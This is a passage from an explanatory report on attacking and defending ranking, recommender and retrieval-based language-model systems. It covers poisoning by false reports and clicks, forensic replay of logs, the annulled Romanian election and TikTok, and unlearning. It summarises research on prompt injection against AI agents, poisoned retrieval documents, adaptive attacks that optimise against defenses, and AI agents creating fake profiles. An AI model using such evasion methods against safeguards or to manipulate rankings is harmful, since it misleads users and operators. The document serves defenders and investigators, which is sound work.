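| Records kept valid during the attack | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Records kept valid, and only fields within the attacker's control | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

An unlimited attack badly damaged the loan model's ranking quality, but nearly all the altered records were nonsense that a lender could reject at once. The model was still unsafe, because an attack designed to produce valid records changed thousands of predictions. The figures are averages over three runs.

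Restricting the attack to fields the attacker controls had opposite effects on the two datasets. According to Zeng and colleagues, the loan model relied on fields that borrowers can influence, while the payment model relied more on data that only the institution controls. A reviewer therefore has to build realistic limits into the attack to learn their effect. The counts include every changed prediction, so they do not equal the number of bad loans or fraudulent payments that got through.

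### After the attacker stops

Seller D's last false clicks drop out of the training data after two Sunday retrainings, but the listing can stay in third place for longer because its higher position also drew clicks from real buyers.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the higher position brings 100 extra clicks from real buyers in the first week after the attack, and each week's extra clicks lead to r times as many in the next. If r is below 1, the total is

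100 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 100 / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5 the attack eventually brings 200 extra clicks, and with r = 0.8 it brings 500. If r is above 1, the effect grows until the listing reaches the top rank or runs out of new buyers. The value of r changes from week to week. It falls if buyers click but don't buy, or if the operator corrects for position when training the model. To estimate r, the reviewer has to keep measuring for several weeks after the attack and compare D's listing with similar ones. Measuring too early causes the opposite error, because changes can take time to appear; Yang and colleagues saw none until 24 to 48 hours after their false visits.

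Some newer recommender systems keep written memories that a language model updates, so a false claim can outlast the account that introduced it. In *VirusCascade*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted four rare phrases in the memory of one simulated user, let that user take part in one round, then removed it. The other 100 simulated users continued normally for four rounds. Of those whose memories picked up a phrase, at least 78% still had one in each later round, compared with 2% in a control run without the planted phrases. Few users adopted a phrase early enough to be followed for all four rounds, so the figure for the longest follow-up comes from about two users per run.

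The claim also spread through shared items to users who had never met the planted user. It reached 34% of the users closest to the planted user, 26% of those one step further away and 7% of the rest. In a second control, the planted user made the same connections without the phrases, and nobody adopted them. This experiment involved writing directly into a user's memory, which an outsider could not do. Hao and colleagues' full attack used only a product description and a few ordinary accounts. After the attack ended, the product was in the top 20 for 38% of users on average, though this figure applies only if the product is already among the candidates the system is ranking.

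Users can also strengthen an attack through their choices. In *The Like Trap* (2026), AI agents used a simulated feed containing posts planted in five stages. The agents liked many posts from the first two stages during the first 100 rounds, and posts from the last stage appeared mainly after that. A test that ended after 50 rounds would have missed most of the effect.

### Putting a range on harm nobody observed

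The reviewer can often count the decisions involved but not the injuries they caused. In that case, an honest reviewer estimates the lowest and highest number of injuries and states the assumption behind each.

Suppose D sold 60 blankets in one week under the false title, and the control run suggests that D would otherwise have sold between 12 and 28. By that estimate, the attack brought D between 32 and 48 extra sales. Competitors lost between 0 and 48 sales, depending on how many of the extra buyers would otherwise have bought a blanket from them. The marketplace may have earned more in fees.

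The lowest estimate of the buyers' loss counts only those who returned the blanket because it was not cashmere. If nine did so and each had overpaid by $30, that estimate is $270 before refunds. If all 60 buyers believed the title and overpaid by the same amount, the highest estimate is $1,800. A short survey of the remaining buyers would narrow this range far more than another test of the ranking.

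The same method can show that a technical result is a poor measure of financial loss. The average loan in Niewzwaag and colleagues' data was about $14,100, so if the 2,411 additional loans were of average size and the borrowers repaid nothing, investors would lose about $34 million. Investors would lose nothing if the lender checked every income and caught every false application. The true loss would depend on how many people lie, how often checks catch them and how much defaulters repay before they stop, none of which the experiment measured.

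*FRAUD-RLA* (2025) points out that fraud investigators see only the transactions that the model scores as most likely to be fraudulent. A successful attack therefore leaves fewer cases for them to find, and a falling count of detected fraud could mean either less crime or better evasion. To estimate how much fraud the model misses, the operator can investigate a random sample of the payments it accepted. If it checks 500 and finds no fraud, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/500, or 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Among 100,000 accepted payments, that would be up to about 600 missed frauds.

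## How is a past attack established from records?

Suppose a seller complains in March that listing C, a blanket, lost third place in January, and asks whether someone attacked it. Unlike a reviewer running a planned test, the investigator has no control run from January and has to find a comparison in whatever records the marketplace kept. The marketplace has retrained its model every Sunday since, so the model that moved C down may no longer exist. The site also permitted every action recorded in its logs, so no single entry stands out as the start of an attack.

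Investigators also start from a result that already looks suspicious. On a large marketplace, many listings fall in the ranking every week for ordinary reasons, and the sellers who fell furthest are the most likely to complain. Anyone who searches thousands of accounts for something odd will find it, even if no attack took place. To guard against this, the investigator can define the pattern before searching, such as new accounts that reported only one seller, and run the same search on similar listings that kept their places.

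### What the operator must have kept

| Record | Use in the investigation |
|---|---|
| Model versions, with formula weights and thresholds | Running the model that made the decision instead of its successor |
| Feature values, and the code that computed them | Finding which measurement changed, and when |
| Scores and lists as the site served them | Establishing what buyers saw after all filters and adjustments |
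| Snapshots of the training data | Retraining with and without the suspect signals |
| Account histories, including sign-up details and deleted activity | Linking accounts and dating the campaign |
| Ranking experiments then running | Ruling out the operator's own changes, and finding groups of users to compare |

The operator has to store feature values at the moment of scoring, because it often cannot recompute them later. If an account was scored in January, "reports in the last seven days" covers a different week when computed in March, and a cleanup may have deleted the reports that counted in January.

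An investigator who doesn't know about old experiments can draw the wrong conclusion. If the marketplace was testing a new formula on half its visitors in January, the formula may have changed C's rank. But an experiment can also serve as the missing control run. Suppose a randomly chosen 5% of visitors saw results from a version that ignored reports but was otherwise identical. If C stayed in third place for them and fell for everyone else, the reports are the likely cause.

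Operators can lose evidence by acting against the attacker. When the video platform TikTok bans an account, it also removes everything the account posted, according to TikTok (2024). Outside researchers can no longer examine those posts, so an operator should save copies before banning an account.

### Finding accounts that act together

Someone with twelve accounts can give each one a different internet address and device, but the accounts still have to act on the same targets. Suppose that in one fortnight 10,000 accounts each report three of the marketplace's 5,000 listings. If they chose at random, the chance that two particular accounts would report the same three listings is about 1 in 20.8 billion. There are about 50 million pairs of accounts, so the expected number of matching pairs is

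50,000,000 / 20,800,000,000 = 0.0024

Random choice would almost never produce even one matching pair, let alone twelve matching accounts.

Real buyers do not choose at random. A seller of counterfeit blankets may attract hundreds of honest reports from people who have never met. For a fairer comparison, the investigator can randomly reassign the reports among accounts, keeping the number that each account sent and each listing received. Repeating this a thousand times shows how many matching groups would arise from popularity alone. To test whether accounts act within the same minute, the investigator can shuffle the report times within each hour, which keeps busy evenings as busy as they were.

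A pattern that chance cannot explain may still have an innocent cause. A popular video about counterfeit blankets could send hundreds of viewers to the same three listings in one evening. Sign-up details can help distinguish one operator from a crowd of real users. Šlerka (2025), in *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu’s TikTok Campaign Playbook*, describes leaked files from a Romanian criminal investigation into more than 20,000 TikTok accounts. The accounts' email addresses all began with "ushakov" or "aleksandrov", followed by five random characters, a format that thousands of real supporters would not choose independently.

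### Replaying the logs

Once the investigator has a list of suspect accounts, the operator can replay the logs without them to estimate what they changed. If the false signals acted as a live feature, the operator recomputes the feature and runs the old model again. If they acted through training, the operator retrains the model. For the false reports against C, three retraining runs might give these results, with D's score still at 0.24:

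| Training data | C's P(report) | C's score | C's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| All logs | 0.0050 | 0.22 | 4 |
| Without reports from the twelve suspect accounts | 0.0025 | 0.27 | 3 |
| Without as many reports from twelve other accounts | 0.0048 | 0.22 | 4 |

The last run, a control, shows that deleting arbitrary reports does not restore C's position. The suspect accounts explain 0.05 of the fall from 0.28 to 0.22. The remaining 0.01 has some other cause, perhaps honest complaints.

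This calculation depends on the list of suspects. If the list includes honest buyers who disliked C's blanket, the replay counts their complaints as the attacker's. The operator can replay the logs with a strict list and a broad one, and report both results.

Replay also becomes less reliable the longer an attack lasts. The first affected retraining used logs from when C was still third, but the next also used a week in which C was fourth and received fewer clicks from real buyers. Deleting the false reports does not restore those clicks, so replaying only the second retraining would understate the harm. No replay can show what buyers would have bought from a list they never saw. C's position in the replay is therefore an inference, and estimating lost sales requires further assumptions about buyers.

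Outsiders rarely have the data to replay a ranking, but X publishes enough for them to replay the ranking of Community Notes, which its users add to misleading posts.

### Tracing a wrong output to its source

Sometimes an investigator has a wrong output but no suspected cause. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022), an early study of this problem cited in *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), traced a neural network's errors to poisoned training data. It grouped training examples by their effect on the model, then discarded groups that the attack did not need until only the suspect data remained. The method requires the model, its training data and a known example of the attack, so an operator who has deleted snapshots of the model or data cannot use it.

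Much of the later work concerns language models that answer questions using documents found by search. An attacker can poison one of these documents without changing the model. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a method that starts from a question the model answered wrongly, retrieves the texts most relevant to it, and identifies those responsible for the answer. The method repeats this until no poisoned text remains among the top results. Checking every document would take too long and could flag harmless ones.

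*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces a logged question and answer back to a document, then to a passage within it, identifying the exact characters responsible. The investigator needs a record of what the model received, but does not need to know how the attacker planted the text.

The most recent of these methods, TRACE, also tries to recover the answer the attacker wanted. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports that TRACE detected over 90% of attacks on nearly all the models tested. With different settings, its false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flagged) could be kept below 10%. An investigator therefore cannot count on getting both results at once. With a more balanced setting, TRACE detected over 80% of attacks.

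A false-positive rate of 10% would be too high for searching ordinary traffic. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers rely on poisoned text. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 80 poisoned answers and 990 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 13 would be correct. Traceback is more useful when somebody already knows that an answer is wrong. *TracLLM* (2025) assumes this and relies on users, fact-checking systems or developers to find the wrong answers. Rankings seldom give such a clear starting point, because placing an item fourth is not false in the way that a wrong answer is.

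### Romania's annulled election

Investigators in Romania have had to reconstruct what happened on TikTok before a presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a little-known independent, won the first round on 24 November 2024 with 22.94% of the vote. He had polled below 1% at the start of the month and at 10.6% a few days before the vote. He declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign.

On 4 December, President Klaus Iohannis released five classified reports about the election, as Euronews (2024) reported. One of them, the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), attributed Georgescu's rise to a coordinated campaign that exploited TikTok's recommendation algorithms. Two days later, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round.

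On 5 December 2024, the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve evidence under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission, online platforms and civil society increase monitoring during Romanian elections* (2024), TikTok had to keep internal documents and information about how its recommender systems work and how it deals with coordinated manipulation. The order covered national elections in the EU from 24 November 2024 to 31 March 2025. It came eleven days after the Romanian vote, so it could preserve only what TikTok still had. The announcement does not mention model versions or the scores behind individual feeds, so the public cannot tell whether these survive.

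The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December over its management of two risks, manipulation of its recommender systems and paid political content (*Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024). The DSA requires platforms to assess and reduce such risks, so the Commission could find that TikTok broke the law without proving that this campaign changed anyone's feed.

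The DSA sets no deadline, and the case was still open in late 2026. In January, the Commission said it was still collecting facts and data, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). On 8 October, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was asking TikTok for a large amount of information and evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

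On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok's feed over harmful content reaching children and vulnerable users. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

The dispute over the election combines three claims: that accounts acted together, that they changed what TikTok recommended, and that this changed votes.

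### Did accounts act together?

The evidence for coordination is strong. A Telegram channel gave Georgescu's supporters videos, hashtags and emoji to post. It also told them to record and alter the videos so that TikTok would treat them as original. TikTok told the Romanian authorities about 1,183 accounts that used #CG11 in all their videos. It said that 76 of them existed only to promote Georgescu, while most belonged to real people who posted voluntarily.

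The size of the network is less certain. The Romanian Intelligence Service described 25,000 accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. It took their lack of shared internet addresses as a sign of a deliberate method. But unrelated supporters would also have separate addresses, so this observation cannot show whether the accounts were coordinated.

The service also said that 797 of the accounts dated from 2016. Critics object that TikTok did not yet exist under that name (for example, Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence*, 2025). The date may still be correct, since TikTok took over the accounts of an older app, Musical.ly, in 2018.

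What TikTok reported changed as it investigated. On 6 December, it said it had found only one network focused on promoting Georgescu, with 78 accounts and 1,781 followers. The next day, it told the Commission that it had neither found nor received any evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with his campaign. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a US congressional staff report strongly critical of the DSA, uses this reply to challenge Romania's version of events.

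However, TikTok made a much larger discovery after that reply. It announced a network of 4,453 fake accounts on 17 December and had banned another 22,764 by 7 January, for a total of 27,217. TikTok did not know who had paid a seller of fake engagement to post comments from these accounts. The accounts had about three followers each and mainly promoted a political party, AUR, and to a lesser extent Georgescu. So a large fake network did exist, but it may not be the one the intelligence service described.

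About 130 influencers also took part in a paid campaign about voting, and Georgescu's supporters filled the comments under their posts with his name. According to Šlerka, Romania's tax authority and journalists found that a public relations agency had commissioned the campaign for the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's. The agency says someone changed its hashtags without its knowledge. The House Judiciary Committee cites reports of this funding as evidence that another Romanian party paid for the alleged Russian campaign. But this funding explains only the influencers' posts, not the Telegram channel or the fake accounts.

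Nobody has publicly established who directed the whole effort, if any one person or group did. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) alleges that a state actor coordinated the accounts. It also says that TikTok considered them "coordinated volunteers" and that no technical traces connected their devices. In May 2025, Šlerka wrote that nobody had yet been able to prove Russian influence.

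### Did the feed change?

Georgescu's videos gained 52 million views in the week from 18 November, compared with 98 million between September and that date. The campaign may have caused this surge, but so may genuine interest in a candidate who was rising in the polls. In a survey of Romanians aged 18 to 35, 73% said they saw content about him often or very often, which shows that he was highly visible but not why.

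The advocacy group Global Witness tested TikTok's feed directly and found that it strongly favored Georgescu over his rival Elena Lasconi. Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, calls it an open question how much of this gap came from malign actors and how much from users' behavior. Global Witness could not compare the feed with one the campaign had not touched.

VIGINUM's *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025) gives a more detailed account of how the manipulation might have worked. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, says that accounts posted large numbers of comments linking Georgescu's name to certain keywords, often under other candidates' videos. It says TikTok's algorithm then treated him as an emerging trend and recommended related videos more widely. This is plausible, but VIGINUM relied mainly on other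 people's analyses, not on TikTok's ranking data.

The Romanian Intelligence Service also offers an explanation that requires no fake accounts. It says TikTok did not label Georgescu's posts as coming from a candidate, so they spread freely while TikTok filtered his rivals' posts. TikTok says it classified every presidential candidate's account as political. If the intelligence service is right, Georgescu would keep part of his advantage in a replay without the suspect accounts.

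TikTok also reported blocking nearly 45 million fake likes in Romania between September and early December, and removing more than 7 million others. The removed likes might have affected the feed before TikTok took them down, but the blocked ones could not have. The totals cover all of Romania and do not show how many likes went to videos about Georgescu.

Šlerka's colleagues paid less than three euros for 1,000 likes on a cat video and received them within ten minutes. Their test showed that TikTok would count purchased likes, at least briefly. They did not measure whether TikTok then recommended the video to more people.

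TikTok could investigate the campaign's effect on its algorithm by replaying feeds from November 2024 without the suspect accounts' comments and likes, if it kept the necessary records. Neither TikTok nor the Commission has published such a replay. Šlerka notes that neither the court's decision nor the intelligence service's report addresses this effect.

### Did votes change?

The argument that the campaign changed votes rests largely on timing, since Georgescu's support and the number of views of his TikTok videos rose together. But people who already intended to vote for him would also have watched more of his videos. VIGINUM acknowledges that online prominence is not enough to explain a candidate's votes. Šlerka points to widespread distrust of the political system, citing a 2024 survey in which up to 90% of young Romanians considered politicians dishonest.

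The constitutional court annulled the result because it found that irregularities had distorted the fairness of the vote and the candidates' equal opportunities. It did not need to estimate how many votes had changed, so the annulment does not settle whether the campaign changed votes. Critics can be right that nobody has proved such an effect even if the court is right that the campaign broke electoral law.

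Prosecutors have also charged Bogdan Peșchir, a businessman who supported Georgescu, with 265 counts of bribing voters with gifts worth about $879,000. If they prove this, it would show an attempt to buy votes directly, without relying on the recommender.

To measure the feed's effect on votes, researchers would need groups of people who saw different amounts of the campaign for reasons unrelated to their politics. A TikTok experiment that randomly gave some users less political content in November 2024 could have provided such groups. Someone would still have had to ask both groups how they voted, because the ballot is secret and TikTok's logs contain no votes.

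## What counts as a remediation, and how is it shown to work?

In conventional security, a remediation usually means installing a patch that removes the vulnerable code, or retiring the vulnerable system. Spring and colleagues contrast this with a mitigation, which reduces the impact but leaves the vulnerable code in place. By this definition, most changes to a learned model are mitigations, because there is no faulty line of code to remove. In the invented marketplace, the ranking model lowers listing C after many reports against it. The operator wants this when the reports are honest, so removing the weakness would also remove something useful.

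Training a new model rarely fixes the vulnerability. Spring and colleagues compare flaws in learning algorithms to flaws in cryptographic algorithms such as MD5, which affect every product that uses the algorithm. A new model that learns in the same way from the same signals will probably have the same kind of weakness, even if attackers need different inputs to exploit it.

An operator can still remediate a single attack path. If engineers remove reports from both the scoring formula and the training data, false reports can no longer change C's score, and anyone who reads the code can confirm this. Seller D could still send false clicks.

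### Where to cut the attack path

The options below follow the order of the attack path, from what the attacker knows to what the system does.

| Step | Change | Cost to honest users | Attack it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Hide or round the scores | Sellers cannot tell why they fell | Estimating scores from positions, or using an older surrogate |
| Access | Limit queries | Large sellers and outside researchers reach the limit | Spreading queries over many accounts |
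| Access | Require a deposit or a verified phone number for each account | Some people cannot join | Buying or stealing established accounts |
| Signal | Discount or drop it | Honest clicks or reports count for less | Manipulating the remaining signals |
| Feature | Combine signals robustly, for instance with a median | A minority with a real complaint has no effect | Outnumbering honest users on listings with few ratings |
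| Score | Delete suspect data and retrain | Buyers under false suspicion lose their influence | Making honest accounts look like part of a campaign |
| Threshold or rank | Add a second check | False alarms and delays | Designing inputs that pass both checks |
| Action | Let a person decide | Slower decisions and human mistakes | Deceiving the person or flooding them with cases |

The first three changes, like Proofpoint's option to remove the score header, do not affect how the model responds to false signals. Rounding also hides less than it seems to. If a site shows scores to the nearest 0.1, a seller can make small edits until the displayed number changes, which reveals that the true score is close to a rounding boundary.

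Dropping a signal can have side effects even when nobody is attacking. Without the penalty for reports, C's score rises from 0.28 to 0.32, which passes the 0.30 threshold and earns C a free place on the home page, so the operator would have to set a new threshold. Suppose the site also has a counterfeit blanket with a predicted click probability of 0.15, a purchase probability of 0.03 and a report probability of 0.02. Its score would rise from 0.05 to 0.45, putting it in first place. Removing features that attackers can easily change, as Cylance did, also discards what those features revealed about files that nobody has manipulated.

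Robust aggregation, such as replacing the mean rating with the median, still uses the ratings but limits how far a few accounts can move the score. Suppose nine honest buyers each give a blanket four stars, and three false accounts each give it one. The mean falls from 4 to 3.25, while the median stays at 4. But if the listing has only two honest four-star ratings, the three false accounts lower the median to 1. The median can also hide honest complaints, as it would if three of twelve buyers gave one star because the dye came off on their clothes.

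*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a second check harms honest sellers. In the experiments, a language model ranked about ten products or web pages at a time, and an attacker added persuasive text to one of them. The defense uses a language model to score each text for five methods of persuasion, such as disparaging named competitors, and moves suspicious items to the bottom of the ranking. Yu and colleagues compared it with two simpler defenses, one that rephrases every listing and one that cuts every listing to 500 characters.

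| Defense | Successful attacks blocked | Honest listings pushed out of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase every listing | 98 of 105 | 4.0% |
| Shorten every listing | 104 of 105 | 4.5% |
| Demote suspicious listings | 104 of 105 | 0.6% |

Shortening and demotion block the same number of attacks, but demotion hurts the few honest sellers it affects much more than shortening does, because their listings go straight to the bottom. In the full test, the defense wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts, which would be 1,200 listings on a site with 100,000. Yu and colleagues therefore record the reason for each flag so that sellers can appeal. If the check also covers customer reviews, seller D might get C demoted by posting an absurdly enthusiastic review on C's page.

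Second checks also take time. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested defenses for AI systems that search documents before answering a question. Using all the defenses together reduced the attack's success rate from 57.5% to 21.3%, but each answer took eleven times as long.

Handing the decision to a person is the remediation closest to retiring the vulnerable system. If an employee chooses the home-page listings, a score of 0.30 no longer triggers anything. But the employee may still pick from the top of the ranking, in which case a falsely raised rank still helps a listing get chosen.

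### Explaining a score without giving away the formula

Hiding scores conflicts with telling people how to improve them, which is a problem for companies that sell security ratings. These companies score organizations on evidence visible from outside, such as email settings, and their customers use the scores when choosing suppliers or arranging insurance. A rated organization wants to know how much fixing a particular problem would raise its score. If the rating company gives exact answers for many possible fixes, the organization can learn a lot about the scoring formula.

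In *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026) tested a surrogate model that approximates one commercial platform's email-security scores. They trained it on the platform's past scores for 5,188 different configurations. Its estimates of existing scores were off by an average of 0.78 points on a 100-point scale.

The surrogate's advice on fixes was much less accurate. For SPF, a protection against forged email, it predicted an average gain of 10.1 points with an average error of 15.0, in only eight test cases. For DMARC, a related protection, it predicted an average gain of 9.7 points with an average error of 8.2, in 51 cases. Hanad and colleagues show three cases in which the surrogate predicted a small loss but the reference gain was 25 points, so an organization that trusted those predictions would have skipped a useful fix.

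A second model flagged these three predictions as unreliable. It set aside 22.6% of the DMARC cases, and the average error in the rest was 6.9 points, which is still large for an average predicted gain of 11.3. Hanad and colleagues did not test how much of the formula someone could recover by querying the surrogate repeatedly. Since its outputs approximate the real scores, a platform would probably also have to limit the number of queries.

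The conflict is less serious when people can follow the advice only by making a real improvement. An organization that adopts DMARC just to raise its score still makes its email harder to forge. The marketplace can safely tell seller D that expensive postage puts buyers off, but telling D how much the word "cashmere" adds to the score would invite abuse. For each explanation, the reviewer should check whether someone could act on it without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

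### Testing the change

Suppose the marketplace decides to count only one report per household. The reviewer and the operator agree on the tests and pass marks before running anything, and use the saved old model for comparison.

| Test | What the reviewer does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | Sends false reports against C from twelve accounts in one household | D passes C on the old model but not on the new one |
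| Variants | Uses 24 accounts, spreads the reports over two weeks, and attacks other products | D succeeds no more often than in the control run |
| Informed attacker | Learns the new rule, uses twelve separate addresses, and has ten attempts | The success rate stays below an agreed limit |
| Honest users | Runs ordinary traffic through both models | Ranking quality holds, few honest listings lose places, and a known counterfeit still falls |

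Testing variants of an attack matters because a defense may work only against the version its designers had in mind. In *SCI-Defense*, the check caught all 120 texts with invented expert endorsements. It caught only one of 120 texts that listed every conceivable user and use of the product, even though those texts improved the item's rank for 17.5% of queries.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) reports a similar limit in malware detection. The MalGuise attack, which rearranges a program without changing what it does, got past the original detector 13% of the time and past a detector trained on MalGuise-altered files about 5% of the time. A different attack got past both detectors every time. However, it requires full knowledge of the model and changes the numbers the model receives instead of the file itself, so a criminal might not be able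 to build a working program that produces those numbers.

A stronger version of the same attack can also defeat a defense. Li and colleagues trained some detectors against mild changes to those numbers, and the better ones missed only 2–5% of mildly altered samples. When changes could be four times as large, one of these detectors missed an average of 70% at one of its settings. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness belongs to the "model-threat pairing", not to the model alone.

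The honest-user test can reverse the choice between two defenses. Li and colleagues' most heavily trained detector cut MalGuise's success rate to about 3%, but its detection of unaltered malware fell by 32–44%. A reviewer who looked only at the attack's success rate would have chosen that detector. Li and colleagues attacked only files that every detector caught in their original form, so that all the detectors were compared on the same files.

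### When the attacker knows about the change

Replaying an old attack, which *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) calls a static evaluation, does not show how an attacker would respond to a new defense. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defense and adjusts the attack to it. In the paper's example, the attack tries to tell whether particular data was used to train a system. One defense cut the attack's accuracy score to 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing, but the score rose to 0.694 after the attacker adapted.

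A defense can do much worse against an attacker who adapts to it than on a fixed test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defenses that protect AI agents from hidden instructions. Some of those with the best results on fixed tests failed against up to 50% of attacks once the attacker optimized against them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve published defenses using a mix of automated search and human guidance.

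Defenses for ranking systems can also weaken when the attack changes. In *SilentRetrieval*, a planted document reached the top ten results for 84.6% of queries. A second model that reordered the results cut this to 73.2%, but the rate rose to 79.4% when the attacker optimized the document against that type of model. The defense still had some value, because preparing the attack then took 42 minutes instead of 15. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, used a coordinated group of AI agents to create fake profiles and found that representative detectors worked less well against this attack.

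A defense that an informed attacker can evade may still reduce harm. Yu and colleagues found that a simple length limit separated attacks from honest texts almost perfectly, because the attacks were long arguments. When the researchers shortened the attacks to the length of honest descriptions, the length check did no better than chance, but the attacks reached the top three only 17.5–19% of the time, compared with 51% at full length. An attacker who optimized short texts from the start might do better than these cut-down versions. The researchers left a full test of their own defense against an informed attacker to future work.

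The reviewer has to decide what this attacker knows and how many times they can try. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* gives its attacker the defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not the model's weights. The attacker may query the defended system for up to ten rounds and see its responses, including any explanations. A marketplace reviewer could use similar limits and report them with the result, since an attacker with a hundred rounds might succeed where one with ten failed.

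### Three hundred failures in a row

Suppose the reviewer repeats an attack 300 times on the new model and it never succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

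The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, the same shortcut used to estimate missed fraud. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 failed trials in a row. If one of the 300 trials succeeds, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

A success rate below 1% may still be too high. If an attack works 0.5% of the time, someone who tries it independently on 200 listings has a 63% chance of at least one success:

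1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 0.63

Rewordings of one search do not count as separate trials here either. If the 300 searches are 30 searches each worded ten ways, and the wording never changes the result, the limit is 9.5%.

Attacks that work through retraining are harder to repeat. On the live marketplace, 300 separate retrainings would take almost six years. The operator can attack 300 listings in one offline retraining, but all the results come from the same model, and another training run might give different results. Attacking fewer listings in each of several retrainings, and reporting how much the results vary between them, gives more reliable evidence.

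The reviewer must also run the attack on the old model. If the attack worked only 0.5% of the time before the change, 300 attempts in a row would all fail 22% of the time even if the change did nothing.

Even 3,000 failed attacks are evidence only about the kind of attack tried. If all the false reports came from one household, the result doesn't show whether the remediation would stop an attacker with twelve addresses.

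### Why deleting the poison may not be enough

Deleting false reports from the logs does not change a model that has already learned from them. The marketplace retrains its model every Sunday, so deleted reports stop affecting it within a week. For *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed team leaders at European companies whose recommender systems serve millions of users. The companies' models reflected deletions only after weekly or monthly retraining, which can take up to a day.

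Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training data without a full retraining. One method continues training on the remaining data, while another trains in the opposite direction on the data to be removed. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods on models that classified images or film reviews. They poisoned a small part of the training data, trained a model, gave each method the exact set of poisoned examples, and measured how much of the attack's effect remained. Each method could use up to 10% of the original training compute. No method removed the effects of every kind of poison.

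Overall accuracy did not reliably show whether the poison was gone. In one experiment, 1,250 poisoned images reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continued training on clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model retrained from scratch. But the same method usually failed against poison meant to make the model misclassify particular images, even though overall accuracy stayed high. Tests of whether the model had been trained on the deleted examples also made most methods look successful when traces of the poison remained.

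Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poisoning is hard to undo. Poisoned examples move the model further than ordinary ones do, so reversing their effect takes more training. They also move it in a direction that clean examples barely affect, so more training on clean data does little to bring it back. Experiments with simpler models supported both explanations.

Results for recommender systems are mixed. *ERASE* added spam equal to 1% of the training data and compared seven unlearning methods with full retraining. On one shopping dataset, one method matched retraining almost exactly, while another lost 99.9% of the ranking quality. These comparisons measure overall recommendation quality, so a good result does not prove that the items the spam promoted lost their advantage.

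*Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation* (Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies recommenders that build each item's identifier from several parts, some of which similar items share. Reducing the score of a lipstick promoted by spam could therefore also hurt similar lipsticks that spam had not promoted, even if the average quality of recommendations hardly changed. The paper's method protects similar items while it removes the effect of the spam. It kept more than 95% of the retrained model's quality, brought the promoted item's exposure close to the retrained level, and ran about a thousand times faster than retraining.

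The experiment also shows why zero exposure is the wrong target. Even a model that had never seen the spam recommended the promoted items to some users. An operator that pushes an item's exposure below that level punishes a seller who may not have ordered the spam.

Full retraining can fail too if the operator has not found all the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which attackers manipulated 1% of the training data. Retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the harm, because the remaining 20% were enough to cause it. One unlearning method did remove a hidden trigger when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on that method, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

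Honest users may also have reinforced the attack. *TRU* (2026), a paper on deleting users' data for privacy reasons, found that full retraining reduced the exposure of the items concerned by only 12–18%, because other users still liked them. In seller D's case, that remaining interest would include real clicks attracted by the higher position. The operator could give those clicks less weight for a few weeks, but this would hurt D somewhat if buyers really liked the blanket.

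Attackers can target unlearning itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit specially designed data and then ask the operator to delete it, which makes some unlearning methods much slower. An operator that promises quick deletion therefore has to test how long deletion takes in the worst case.

### When no fix is known

A reviewer who knows of no fix should still record how often the attack works, who watches for it and when someone will test again. For the false reports, an entry with invented numbers might read:

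| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change made | The site counts one report per household |
| Remaining success rate | Twelve accounts at separate addresses pushed C below D in 14 of 60 offline trials (23%, 95% interval 14–35%) |
| Not tested | Accounts more than a year old |
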